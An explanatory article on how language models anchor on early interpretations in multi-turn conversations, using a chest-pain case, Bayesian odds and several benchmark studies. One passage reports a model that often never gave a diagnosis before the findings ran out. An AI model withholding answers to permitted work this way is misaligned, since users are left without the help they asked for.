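# Anchoring on earlier framings in multi-turn conversations with language models

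## What it means for a model to anchor on an earlier framing

Anchoring, in a conversation with a language model, is the error of giving an early interpretation of a problem more weight in the final answer than the evidence as a whole warrants. Users seldom put everything relevant into the first message, so the model has to answer partly by guessing what they want or what is wrong. Later messages may show that the guess was mistaken. A model that anchors keeps the guess anyway, or revises it too little. The term comes from the psychology of human judgement, and doctors use it for a common cause of misdiagnosis.

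Newer models still lose accuracy when a task arrives in pieces. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compared eight models, including GPT-5.6, and found that spreading the same task over several messages lowered mean accuracy by 36 percentage points. On programming tasks, however, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85 percent accuracy in every multi-message condition. Anchoring accounts for an unknown share of the overall loss, because a model can also fail in a long conversation when it has lost information or never had it, and the wrong answer may look the same.

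### A case of chest pain

A clinician tells a model about a 62-year-old man who is pale and sweating, with sudden, severe chest pain. The model replies that a heart attack is the most likely cause and recommends an ECG, a blood test and a drug to prevent clotting. In a second message, the clinician adds that the pain feels like tearing and goes through to the back. In a third, the clinician reports a systolic blood pressure of 168 in the right arm and 122 in the left.

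Both additions favour a torn aorta, or aortic dissection. A tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery lets blood push between the layers of the wall, which can reduce blood flow to one arm. The distinction is urgent because the anti-clotting drugs that help in a heart attack can make a torn aorta bleed fatally. The patient is invented, but the confusion is familiar. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (Awanzo and Thompson, 2025), a review of research on critical care, uses a torn aorta first mistaken for a heart attack as its example of anchoring.

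A model that revises might now answer, "The back pain and the difference in blood pressure between the arms make a torn aorta more likely than a heart attack. Hold the anti-clotting drug I recommended and get an urgent CT scan of the aorta." A model that anchors might answer, "Pain from a heart attack can spread to the back, and blood pressure often differs between the arms in older patients. The findings still fit a heart attack best. Continue with the plan above."

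The second answer mentions both new findings, and its general statements about medicine are defensible. Its mistake is to fit each finding to a heart attack without comparing how well a torn aorta would explain it.

### What the model reads when it replies

Each message in a conversation, from the user or from the model, is a turn. Before the model writes a reply, the software around it assembles a text called the context, which normally contains every earlier turn, the model's own included, followed by the newest message. The model processes that text afresh for each reply. Ordinary chat does not alter the model's internal parameters between turns, so the model has no private recollection of the conversation apart from what the context contains. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, a study from Meta, write the history at the user's turn *t* as

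*D*ₜ = (*u*₁, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *u*ₜ)

where each *u* is a turn from the user and each *a* a turn from the assistant.

By the third message about the chest pain, the context contains both the patient's symptoms and the model's earlier statement that "a heart attack is the most likely cause". The model derived that statement from the first message and its training, so it adds no new fact about the patient. If the model treats the statement as additional evidence, it counts the first message twice. The software can leave the model's earlier replies out of the context, and *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites work in which doing so sometimes did not make the conversation worse.

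### How an early answer becomes a defended one

The interpretation that a model adopts early in a conversation is its first reading, or earlier framing. PSNet, the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, distinguishes premature closure, which is diagnosing from preliminary or incomplete information, from anchoring, which is failing to reconsider a provisional diagnosis when new information conflicts with it. In the chest-pain case, the model would close prematurely if its first reply declared a heart attack without asking where the pain went or what else might cause it. A model can also anchor without having closed prematurely. For example, it could reasonably begin with "Probably a heart attack, but other causes are possible" and then fail to reconsider that diagnosis when the user's later messages conflict with it.

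Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a long review of the psychological research, defines confirmation bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor an existing belief. A model that asks the clinician about the patient's cholesterol and family history of heart attacks, but never about the back, is seeking evidence in a way that favors a heart attack. Explaining away is a biased way of interpreting evidence, in which the model reinterprets a contrary finding so that it seems to fit, as in the remark that heart-attack pain can spread to the back.

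These errors can reinforce one another. Once clinicians settle on a diagnosis, it shapes the questions they ask next, the answers support it, and a contrary finding then looks like an exception. Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, describes this sequence in a real patient. A 44-year-old man came to hospital after two days of headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, a biopsy showed inflamed blood vessels, and the specialists provisionally diagnosed vasculitis, a disease that inflames the vessels. Newman-Toker considers that a reasonable working diagnosis. The man felt better on steroids and another drug, and the team apparently gave his improvement too much weight as confirmation. Steroids also relieve the swelling around a brain tumour, so the improvement did little to distinguish vasculitis from a tumour.

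Meanwhile, repeated scans showed the masses growing. Over the months of follow-up, the clinicians became certain of the provisional diagnosis, recorded it as certain in the chart, and did not reconsider it. Four months after his first visit, the man returned disoriented and unable to use or understand language properly, and a second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. The chart played a role similar to that of a model's context, because clinicians who consulted it reread their own earlier conclusion without their original doubt.

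### From numbers to interpretations

Anchoring originally referred to numerical estimates. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 for groups that started from 10 and 45 for groups that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to insufficient adjustment, in which people move away from the starting point in the right direction but stop too soon.

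A second experiment of theirs is closer to a model's situation in conversation, because the participants supplied the anchor themselves. High-school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, which one group saw in ascending order and the other in descending order. The students didn't have time to finish, so they presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated. The median estimate was 512 for the ascending sequence and 2,250 for the descending one, and the correct answer is 40,320. Both groups started from the result of their own incomplete computation, and a model's first reply is a similar starting point.

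An interpretation differs from a number in two ways. First, the number on the wheel had no bearing on the United Nations, so it deserved no weight, whereas the first reading of the chest pain rests on real symptoms and deserves some, though it is hard to say how much. Second, a number only shifts an estimate along a scale, but "heart attack" changes what the next finding seems to mean. Nickerson describes an experiment with pictures by Bruner and Potter (1964) that shows this. They showed people a slide too blurred to recognise and gradually brought it into focus, asking at each step what it was. People who had formed a guess from the blurred versions kept it even when the picture was clear enough for newcomers to identify correctly.

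Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that research on doctors can confuse the two biases. They discuss an experiment in which a patient in a written case suggests a diagnosis and the doctor's judgement shifts towards it. In their view, the suggestion is not a neutral anchor because it activates a specific hypothesis, and a doctor who then clings to that hypothesis may be showing confirmation bias instead of anchoring, or as well as it. They use "anchoring" for the initial weighting of information and "confirmation bias" for the processing that follows, but grant that the two often occur together in practice. The objection applies equally to language models. If anchoring is defined by its outcome, as too much weight on a first reading, it includes both processes, and a wrong final answer is not enough to tell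 which one produced it. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Martínez and Martínez suggest a structured delay or alternative starting points to counter anchoring, and a deliberate search for disconfirming evidence to counter confirmation bias.

### How far the evidence should move the answer

To call a weight excessive one needs a standard for the right weight. Bayes' rule, the basic law of reasoning from uncertain evidence, provides it. For two competing hypotheses it takes a short form:

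posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by that of the other before a finding, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The ratio was roughly 1 for the improvement on steroids in Newman-Toker's patient, who could have felt better on them with either disease.

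The ratios for several findings multiply if the findings are independent given the disease. In the running case, independence means that among heart-attack patients, those with tearing back pain are no more likely than the others to have unequal arm pressures, and the same holds among patients with a torn aorta.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a heart attack and a torn aorta are the only candidates and that, given the first message, a heart attack is 20 times as probable as a torn aorta. Suppose also that tearing back pain is 10 times as common with a torn aorta as with a heart attack, and unequal arm pressures 8 times as common. The back pain then divides the odds for a heart attack by 10, and the unequal pressures divide them by 8.

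| Evidence so far | Odds, heart attack to torn aorta | Probability of a heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| Tearing back pain added | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Unequal arm pressures added | 1 to 4 | 20% |

A heart attack is still the more likely diagnosis after the back pain is known. A model is right to keep that diagnosis at this point, although its confidence should have dropped considerably, and a one-in-three chance of a torn aorta is enough to justify a scan. Keeping the diagnosis becomes an error only after the arm pressures are known. Persistence despite contrary evidence therefore does not prove anchoring, and a test that penalised all such persistence would reward models for changing their answers too easily.

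The order of the findings does not change the result. If the arm pressures come first, the odds go from 20 to 1 down to 2.5 to 1, and the back pain then takes them to the same 1 to 4. This holds even when the findings are not independent, because the probability of seeing both under a given disease does not depend on which one the clinician typed first. It does assume that the order itself carries no information and that the later messages add to the earlier ones. If the clinician writes that the first message described a different patient, the 20 to 1 odds no longer apply.

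People's judgments can depend on the order in which they see evidence. Nickerson reports an experiment by Peterson and DuCharme (1967) in which participants watched 60 draws of coloured chips and judged which of two urns the chips came from. The first 30 draws favoured one urn and the next 30 favoured the other, so the evidence was equally strong for both by the end. Participants still leaned towards the urn that the early draws had favoured. Lin and colleagues found an order effect in two Gemini models on writing, planning and coding tasks. Gemini-2.5-Pro succeeded on 50.0 percent of tasks when the clarified request came first and on 42.8 percent when an ambiguous version came first, with equivalent information by the end. For Gemini-2.5-Flash the figures were 55.4 and 45.7 percent. Lin and colleagues treat the gap as only an initial sign, because a message's position, particularly its recency,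 can affect a model for other reasons.

The same arithmetic shows how different errors lead to the same wrong diagnosis. A model that adjusts too little might give each finding the square root of its proper ratio and finish at about 2.2 to 1 for a heart attack. A model that explains away the back pain in effect sets that finding's ratio to 1 and finishes at 2.5 to 1. If a model weighs everything correctly but also treats its own first reply as a second opinion worth 5 to 1, it finishes at 5 to 4, again for a heart attack. Nickerson describes a habit that makes it easy to explain a finding away. People consider how probable the finding is if their favoured hypothesis is true, and neglect how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Heart attacks do sometimes cause back pain, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how often a torn aorta causes it.

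The opposite error is to discard the starting point. Westover, Westover and Bianchi (2011), in *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning*, give the example of children who come to an emergency department with abdominal pain. In their invented figures, 11 percent have appendicitis, and fever is present in 56 percent of those with appendicitis and 13 percent of those without. Most physicians, when asked how likely appendicitis is in a child with fever, answer something near 56 percent, as though the new finding replaced the base rate. The correct answer is 36 percent. Evidence raises or lowers the prior probability, and a model can likewise legitimately start from its first reading.

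### Forgetting, ignorance and deference

Several other failures can produce the same wrong answer. Lin and colleagues distinguish forgetting, in which the relevant message is missing from the context that the model effectively uses, from a failure to update, in which the message is present but the model does not revise the status of its earlier hypothesis. A model that can list both arm pressures on request and still diagnoses a heart attack has probably not forgotten them, though listing them does not prove that it used them in the diagnosis. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark that scores six aspects of long conversations, provides some evidence that remembering and updating are different abilities. Models' rankings on keeping track of a changing situation correlated only 0.47 to 0.64 with their rankings on four of the other five aspects, including memory.

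Ignorance is an easier explanation to rule out. A model that doesn't know that unequal arm pressures suggest a torn aorta will miss the diagnosis however the findings are presented. Putting all the findings in a single message in a new conversation is usually enough to test for this. If the model then names the torn aorta, it has the knowledge, and something else must explain its failure in the longer conversation. People also anchor when they have the relevant knowledge. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* (Prakash, Bihari and colleagues, 2017) reports anchoring in about three quarters of 70 simulated emergencies, although all the first-year doctors taking part knew how the conditions present.

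Sycophancy, agreeing with a user's stated view at the expense of accuracy, has a different source from anchoring. The clinician in the running case never proposes a diagnosis, so a model that sticks to the heart attack is keeping its own first interpretation. If the clinician had opened with "I'm sure it's his heart", the same final answer could be deference. Sycophancy can also make a model abandon a correct answer. A model that has rightly moved to the torn aorta may drop that diagnosis when the clinician merely expresses doubt. Models differ widely in how often they do this. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), the Claude model kept 98 percent of its correct answers when users queried them, while the DeepSeek model kept between 57 and 69 percent. Instructing a model to reconsider more readily might reduce anchoring, but it could also make the model abandon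 correct answers more often.

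## Answering before the evidence is in

Models tend to form a first reading of a request quickly, and they can then anchor on it. When a request has gaps, a model can ask about them, answer separately for each possibility, or fill them with guesses and answer in full. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models tasks whose opening message left out most of the details. When the task was to write a database query or commands for a software tool, the models usually attempted a complete answer in their first reply.

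One of their arithmetic problems shows how a guess gets into an answer. The user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers just before the last message will probably answer three hours, the time it takes to make 60 snowballs at 20 an hour. That answer rests on the unstated assumption that no snowballs melt. Jay loses eight snowballs an hour to melting, so he gains only 12, and the right answer is five hours.

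### Cutting a task into pieces

Laban and colleagues made these conversations from existing test questions. A language model split each complete instruction into pieces, or shards, and the researchers checked and edited them by hand. The first piece gives the overall aim, and each of the others adds one detail. The details can come in any order. In most of the tasks, GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever best suited the conversation, so a model that asked about one of the details would get it next. An automatic grader scored every full answer. The conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out, and only the model's best answer counted.

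The six tasks were writing Python functions, database queries and tool commands, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction arrived one piece at a time than when it arrived complete, and scores fell by 39 percent on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, fell from 97.4 to 68.1 on Python functions and from 97.3 to 43.8 on database queries. Splitting and rewording the instructions explain little of the drop, because models that received all the pieces at once, as a list, kept 95.1 percent of their original score.

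These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* shows that newer models still have the problem.

A lower average can mean that a model has become unable to do some tasks, or that it now does them only some of the time. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues ran each model ten times on each instruction, for more than 200,000 conversations in all. From the scores *S*₁ to *S*ₙ on one instruction, each between 0 and 100, they calculated three quantities:

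average performance = (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *S*ₙ) / *n*

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly the model's score in a good run, and unreliability is the difference between its scores in a good run and a bad one. Suppose a model with complete instructions solves nine tasks out of ten in every run, for an average of 90. If it then solves only six of the tasks, but solves those in every run, its average and aptitude both drop to 60 and its unreliability stays at 0. If it instead solves the same nine tasks in about two runs out of three, its average also drops to 60, but its aptitude stays at 90 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 90.

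The real results looked more like the second case. When the instructions came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16 percent on average and unreliability rose by 112 percent, so scores from a good run and a bad run of the same task differed by about 50 points. Aptitude is a generous measure, since a model can score 100 on a pass-or-fail task by succeeding in only two of ten runs. Still, models given instructions in pieces often failed tasks that they were able to solve in other runs.

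Chance in the first few replies may explain much of that spread. Language models pick their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions fell from 17.8 to 2.8. In sharded conversations it stayed around 30, even when the simulated user was also set to temperature zero. Laban and colleagues attribute this to tiny differences in an early turn that grow over the following ones. On this account, how well a run goes depends on whether the model's early guess happens to be right.

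Two further experiments help narrow down the cause. In the first, the researchers cut 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. Two pieces were enough to raise GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 to 49, so the trouble doesn't require a long conversation. In the second, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document that arrived two sentences at a time, and they did about as well as when they had the whole document at once. The models seem to have trouble when a later message should change work they have already done. A new sentence in a document seldom changes how the earlier ones should be translated, but learning that snowballs melt makes the earlier answer wrong.

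### Whether the early answer does the damage

Laban and colleagues also sorted the conversations by when the model made its first full attempt. They could do this only for Python functions and arithmetic, because in the other tasks nearly all first attempts came at the start. When the first attempt fell in the first fifth of the conversation, the average score was 30.9. It rose with each later fifth, to 40.5, 51.7, 60.4 and 64.4. The scoring should have favoured conversations with early first attempts, because they contained more attempts and the best one counted.

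This correlation has other possible explanations. Some problems may both invite an early answer and be harder to solve. The measure itself could also produce part of the pattern. A conversation stops at the first correct answer, so a model that answers correctly in turn two of a possible five has a two-turn conversation. If Laban and colleagues divided only the turns that took place into fifths, that early success would fall in the latest group and raise its score. Their description doesn't make clear whether they used those turns or all the possible ones. The trend is also less uniform than they suggest, since three of the 15 models scored lower in the last group than in the one before it.

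An experiment that controls the timing avoids some of these problems. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test called MINT from 1,035 multiple-choice cases in five medical question sets. They divided each case into short messages, about nine on average, and gave them to 11 models in two ways. In one version, the model saw the question and answer options first, and at every turn it could wait, answer or change its answer. They told it to wait if it had too little information. In the other version, the model saw the same messages in order, but the question and options appeared only at the end.

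When models saw the question first, many answered before they had all the evidence. Fang and colleagues report that over 55 percent of answers came within the first two turns, though they don't specify whether this figure covers all 11 models or only GPT-5-mini, whose results they chart alongside it. Med42-70B, a model adapted for medicine, answered in 99.9 percent of cases after seeing only the question and options, with no information about the patient. GPT-5-mini did so in 5.9 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 3.7 percent. In nine-turn cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first answered at turn 6.5 on average, and those first answers were 6.4 percentage points less accurate than its answers to complete cases. GPT-5-mini first answered at turn 3.7 on average, and the difference was 15.7 points.

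An answer based on a third of the case is, unsurprisingly, less accurate than one based on all of it. Any lasting harm from answering early would show up in the final answers, because by then the model has the same information in both versions. The table gives results for the 600 cases from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. It includes only models that almost always gave an answer, because the accuracy figures appear to exclude unanswered cases.

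| Model | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Correct when the question came last | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 20.0% | 1.7% |
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 18.9% | 1.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% | 30.9% | 3.5% |
| Med42-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% | 34.2% | 4.3% |
| Med42-8B | 38.7% | 48.9% | 62.5% | 19.7% | 9.5% |
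| OLMo-2-7B | 31.1% | 29.4% | 39.0% | 17.6% | 19.2% |

Answering early barely lowered GPT-5-mini's final accuracy, which was 94.8 percent, compared with 95.5 percent when it received the full case in a single message. Its first answer was wrong in 23.5 percent of cases, but it corrected about 85 percent of those mistakes and rarely gave up a right answer. GPT-OSS-20B did slightly better after answering early than when the question came last.

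The two Med42 models' final accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower when they saw the question first, which is consistent with anchoring on their early answers. OLMo-2-7B's final accuracy also fell by about 10 points, but anchoring is an unlikely reason because the model changed its answer at some point in 93 percent of cases and lost right answers slightly more often than it gained them. Accuracy may fall by the same amount whether a model keeps changing its answer or sticks to its first one, so identifying anchoring also requires a record of the changes.

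GPT-5-mini's recovery in MINT contrasts with what Laban and colleagues saw, and the format may be one reason. At every turn, MINT's instructions listed "change" as one of three possible actions, which invited the model to reconsider. The model's earlier replies consisted of an action, an option and a confidence number, so the context contained no argument for the first answer. In the sharded conversations, nobody invited the model to reconsider, and its earlier replies could include a whole program or a worked solution. MINT therefore shows that some models can easily drop an early answer, but it didn't test whether they would do so after defending that answer at length.

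### What sets off an early answer

Some kinds of evidence may trigger an answer more readily than others. Fang and colleagues took 249 MedQA cases with laboratory results and moved those results to turn 2, 5 or 10 of a ten-turn conversation. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer at the same turn as the results in 75.0 percent of cases when they came at turn 2, 13.9 percent when they came at turn 5, and 8.3 percent when they came at turn 10. For results at turn 2, the rate was 88.0 percent for diseases that doctors diagnose mainly from laboratory tests and 45.5 percent for other diseases.

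The percentages for GPT-5-mini appear to come from only 36 cases, 25 of them diseases that depend on laboratory tests. The contrast also exaggerates how much the results prompt the model to answer, because a model that usually answers around turn 4 has already given most of its first answers by turn 10. The timing of the results made little difference to accuracy. Across the larger set, GPT-5-mini's first answers were correct in 76.8, 77.6 and 77.1 percent of cases with early, middle and late results.

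Fang and colleagues nevertheless advise holding back such findings, which they say prevents a drop in accuracy of up to 23.3 percent. That number matches a different comparison in their data, where the laboratory results came late in both versions and the position of the question made the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was correct in 92.4 percent of cases when the question came last, while its first answers were correct in 69.1 percent when the question came first.

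The question itself may be a more basic trigger. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested whether models notice when no available answer is right. They used multiple-choice questions from MedQA and from AfriMed-QA, a set drawn from African medical schools, and deleted the correct option from half of them. Although the instructions allowed the models to abstain, five models picked one of the remaining options in 55 to 81 percent of the altered questions on MedQA and 53 to 82 percent on AfriMed-QA. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so least often and Claude Opus 4.7 most often. GPT-5.4 was in between, at 64 percent on MedQA and 68 percent on AfriMed-QA.

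Deleting an option still leaves the model with all the evidence about the patient, so it may work out the diagnosis, fail to find it in the list and choose the nearest match. Handler and colleagues also ran a test closer to conversation, using 181 health questions that physicians had marked as low-risk but missing necessary context. The models answered without asking for that context between 73 percent (GPT-5.4) and 96 percent (DeepSeek R1) of the time. On 180 questions where the missing details might conceal an emergency, the failure rate was only 5 to 36 percent.

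Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond better to signs of danger than to missing information. That may be so, but they graded low-risk and urgent questions by different standards. A model failed a low-risk question if it didn't ask for more information, and an urgent one if it gave advice without directing the patient to suitable care. A model could therefore pass an urgent question by recommending a hospital, without detecting that information was missing. GPT-5.4 also judged the main results, including its own, which were the best on the low-risk questions. Prompts that urged caution lowered the failure rates, but many failures remained.

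Results from real clinical records are similar. Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, built a test called Safe-Psych from 1,048 anonymised notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital, translated into English. Each note has up to five sections, starting with the patient's symptoms, followed by psychiatric history and examinations. Two psychiatrists read every note and decided whether it supported a diagnosis and, if so, from which section onwards. A third settled disagreements about whether the note had enough information and what the diagnosis was.

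Presacan and colleagues first gave the models whole notes and told them to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. Most models diagnosed more than 60 percent of the patients whose notes the psychiatrists considered insufficient. That estimate is rough, since the two psychiatrists agreed that a note was insufficient in only 9 percent of cases. The researchers then revealed the notes section by section and simply asked for a diagnosis. After the first section, when the psychiatrists would have wanted more information, GPT-5.4 asked for more in about a quarter of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than a tenth, and Claude Opus 4.6 in more than half.

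Models were less accurate when they diagnosed too early than when they diagnosed on time. The two groups of diagnoses involve different patients, so timing may not account for all of the difference. Explicitly allowing the models to ask questions or abstain made early diagnoses rarer, but the models then missed many diagnoses that the notes supported.

### Stopping too soon

In Safe-Psych, a diagnosis ends the case, so a model can't correct it later as GPT-5-mini did in MINT. The same can happen in practice when a user acts on the first answer without giving the model the remaining information. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, examined how much models lose by diagnosing before they have seen all the findings. They turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of about 26 findings each, with ten possible diagnoses. After each finding, the model either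 waited for the next one or gave a diagnosis it couldn't change.

Feng and colleagues count an answer as too soon if it comes before the findings rule out all nine wrong diagnoses. Three language models independently marked where this happens in each case, and the researchers kept only cases on which all three agreed exactly. On average, the point came after 21 findings. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds reviewed 200 of the cases and judged 94 percent of them accurate. The standard is stricter than clinical practice, where a doctor often has to treat the most likely disease before ruling out every other. But it matches the instructions given to the models being tested, which were to wait until only one diagnosis remained possible.

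Qwen3-8B, a small model, gave its diagnosis too soon in 99.1 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 24.6 percent. Thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it replies, made early diagnosis much more common. All seven models that Feng and colleagues tested this way diagnosed too soon in at least 94 percent of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate rose to 97.3 percent, and its diagnostic accuracy fell from 70.5 to 28.5 percent. Laban and colleagues found that their two reasoning models lost about as much performance in sharded conversations as the other models did. They suggest that longer replies leave more room for assumptions.

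Lack of medical knowledge is not the main explanation. Feng and colleagues measured the probability that each model assigned to the ten diagnoses. In cases where the model had not yet answered when the evidence became sufficient, the correct diagnosis had an average probability of 70 to 86 percent. The order of the findings also mattered, since rearranging the ones that came before that point, without altering them, changed the outcome in 29 to 53 percent of cases. If the first diagnosis is final, the order determines which findings the model has seen when it answers.

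Some models wait too long to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 diagnosed too soon in only 11.3 percent of cases, but in 59.8 percent it still had not given a diagnosis when the findings ran out. A test that measured only premature answers would rank it far ahead of Qwen3.8-27B, which answered too soon in about half of the same cases. But when the cases it left undiagnosed are counted as failures, Claude Opus 4.8 diagnosed 34.2 percent of the patients correctly, compared with 60.9 percent for Qwen3.8-27B.

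To measure the effect of early diagnoses, Feng and colleagues reran the cases in which a model had stopped too soon. They replaced every early diagnosis with "wait" until the evidence was sufficient, then let the model decide for itself again. Depending on the model, 32.9 to 50.5 percent of these cases turned from failures into successes. Far fewer turned from successes into failures, and the net gain was 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points.

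The procedure depends on knowing in advance when the evidence will suffice, so it measures the damage but could not prevent it in real use. It also changed more than the amount of evidence, because "wait" replaced the early diagnosis and the context never contained the model's mistake. A model might gain less from new findings if it also rereads its own wrong diagnosis.

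## How a model's own earlier answers hold it in place

A model's answer becomes part of the context for every later reply. To measure the effect of rereading that answer, an experiment has to keep the problem the same and vary whether the model can see it.

### Showing or hiding the first answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, reports such an experiment with questions about the latitude of cities. In one question, the choices for the latitude of Ban Pa Sak were 16.8 and 25.3 degrees. The questions were moderately hard, and Gemma 3 12B, the small Google model the researchers studied most closely, got about three quarters of them right.

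In the first turn, the model chose an option. In the second, it received advice presented as coming from another language model, then gave a final answer. The researchers wrote this advice themselves so that it supported the first answer, contradicted it or gave no answer. The prompt also stated the supposed adviser's accuracy, from 50 percent (chance) to 100 percent, and either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with the letters "xx". Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations of these conditions.

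The hidden condition replaces the model's answer with "xx", which erases it completely for the model. This would be impossible with people, who remember what they have just said.

Averaged over the three kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1 percent of trials when the answer was visible to it and in 32.5 percent when the answer was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, those rates rose to 39.2 percent and 85.0 percent. Gemma never changed a visible answer unless the adviser disagreed.

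The effect on confidence is more telling than how often the model kept its answer, because keeping an answer is not an error in itself and some of the changes in the hidden condition were due to chance. Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities that the model assigned to the two options, rescaled to match how often it was right. When the adviser gave no answer and the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence in its first choice was almost exactly what it should have been. When Gemma could see that choice, its confidence was too high by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the context contained nothing new about the city.

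Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias, the tendency to think better of an option after choosing it. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025) had already reported signs of it in tests of 19 models, using tasks adapted from research on people. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the visible answer acts as a proxy for the evidence that produced it, which would mean the model counts that evidence twice.

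Three other models also changed their earlier answers less often when they could see them. The difference was 16.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B, 15.3 for GPT-4o and 24.5 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. All of these models are now well behind the best available, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current models.

### Why the answer sticks

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma keeps its earlier answers simply by copying them, without rechecking the question. They used a task that Gemma always gets right, picking the even number out of two, and in some trials replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5 percent of the time and its own correct answer only 8.8 percent of the time, so it must have rechecked the question. It still kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of the trials where the answer had been replaced, though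 misleading advice may account for some of those.

Another possibility is that models give more weight to whatever is in the context than to what they learned in training. To check, the researchers invented cities and put 400 of them, with their latitudes, into the context. The bias remained even when both Gemma's first answer and the facts were in the context. Gemma changed its answer in 17.2 percent of trials when its first answer was visible and 33.2 percent when it was hidden.

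The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2 percent of trials when it was visible and 31.3 percent when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model is staying consistent with itself, not anchoring on any answer it sees. But the new prompt also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown, a warning Gemma never received about its own answers. Part of the effect could therefore come from the warning.

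### Overconfident and easily swayed

Users complain both that models are stubborn and that they give in as soon as someone objects. Kumaran and colleagues found both errors in the same experiment by comparing the models with an ideal observer, a reasoner that follows Bayes' rule exactly.

Suppose a model is 75 percent confident in option b and an adviser with 70 percent accuracy chooses a. If b is right, the adviser has made a mistake, which has a probability of 0.3. If a is right, the adviser's choice has a probability of 0.7. The model's confidence in b should therefore become

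(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.225 / 0.400 ≈ 0.56

The model should be much less sure of b but still keep it. With two options, an ideal observer switches only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the observer's confidence in its own answer.

Gemma overreacted to disagreement. With its first answer hidden, its confidence in that answer fell by an average of 2.58 times the ideal amount when the adviser chose the other option. In the example, a drop that large would lower its confidence from 0.75 to about 0.27, and it would switch. An adviser with 50 percent accuracy is no better than chance and should have no influence, yet Gemma usually switched when such an adviser disagreed and its initial confidence was below about 0.77. When an adviser with 70 percent accuracy disagreed, Gemma usually switched if its initial confidence was below 0.96, but the right threshold is 0.70.

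When the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence rose by only about 1.1 times the ideal amount. Kumaran and colleagues see no confirmation bias here, because the model did not give extra weight to advice that supported its choice.

The ideal figures rest on the assumption that the model and the adviser make mistakes independently, but the prompt describes the adviser as trained on exactly the same dataset, which suggests that their mistakes would be correlated. Also, when the first answer is hidden, nothing in the context shows that the advice contradicts it, so Gemma could detect a disagreement only by working out its own answer again. Some of the apparent sensitivity to contradiction may be a tendency to follow the only answer shown, although that would not easily explain why agreement had so little extra effect.

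Both errors can occur at once because they push confidence in opposite directions. Seeing its own answer makes a model too confident in it, and opposing advice then lowers that confidence too far. The table shows how far the models' average confidence in their first choice was above or below the ideal.

| Model | Answer shown, no advice | Answer hidden, opposing advice | Answer shown, opposing advice |
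|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.21 | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.14 | −0.34 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | +0.14 | −0.31 | −0.25 |

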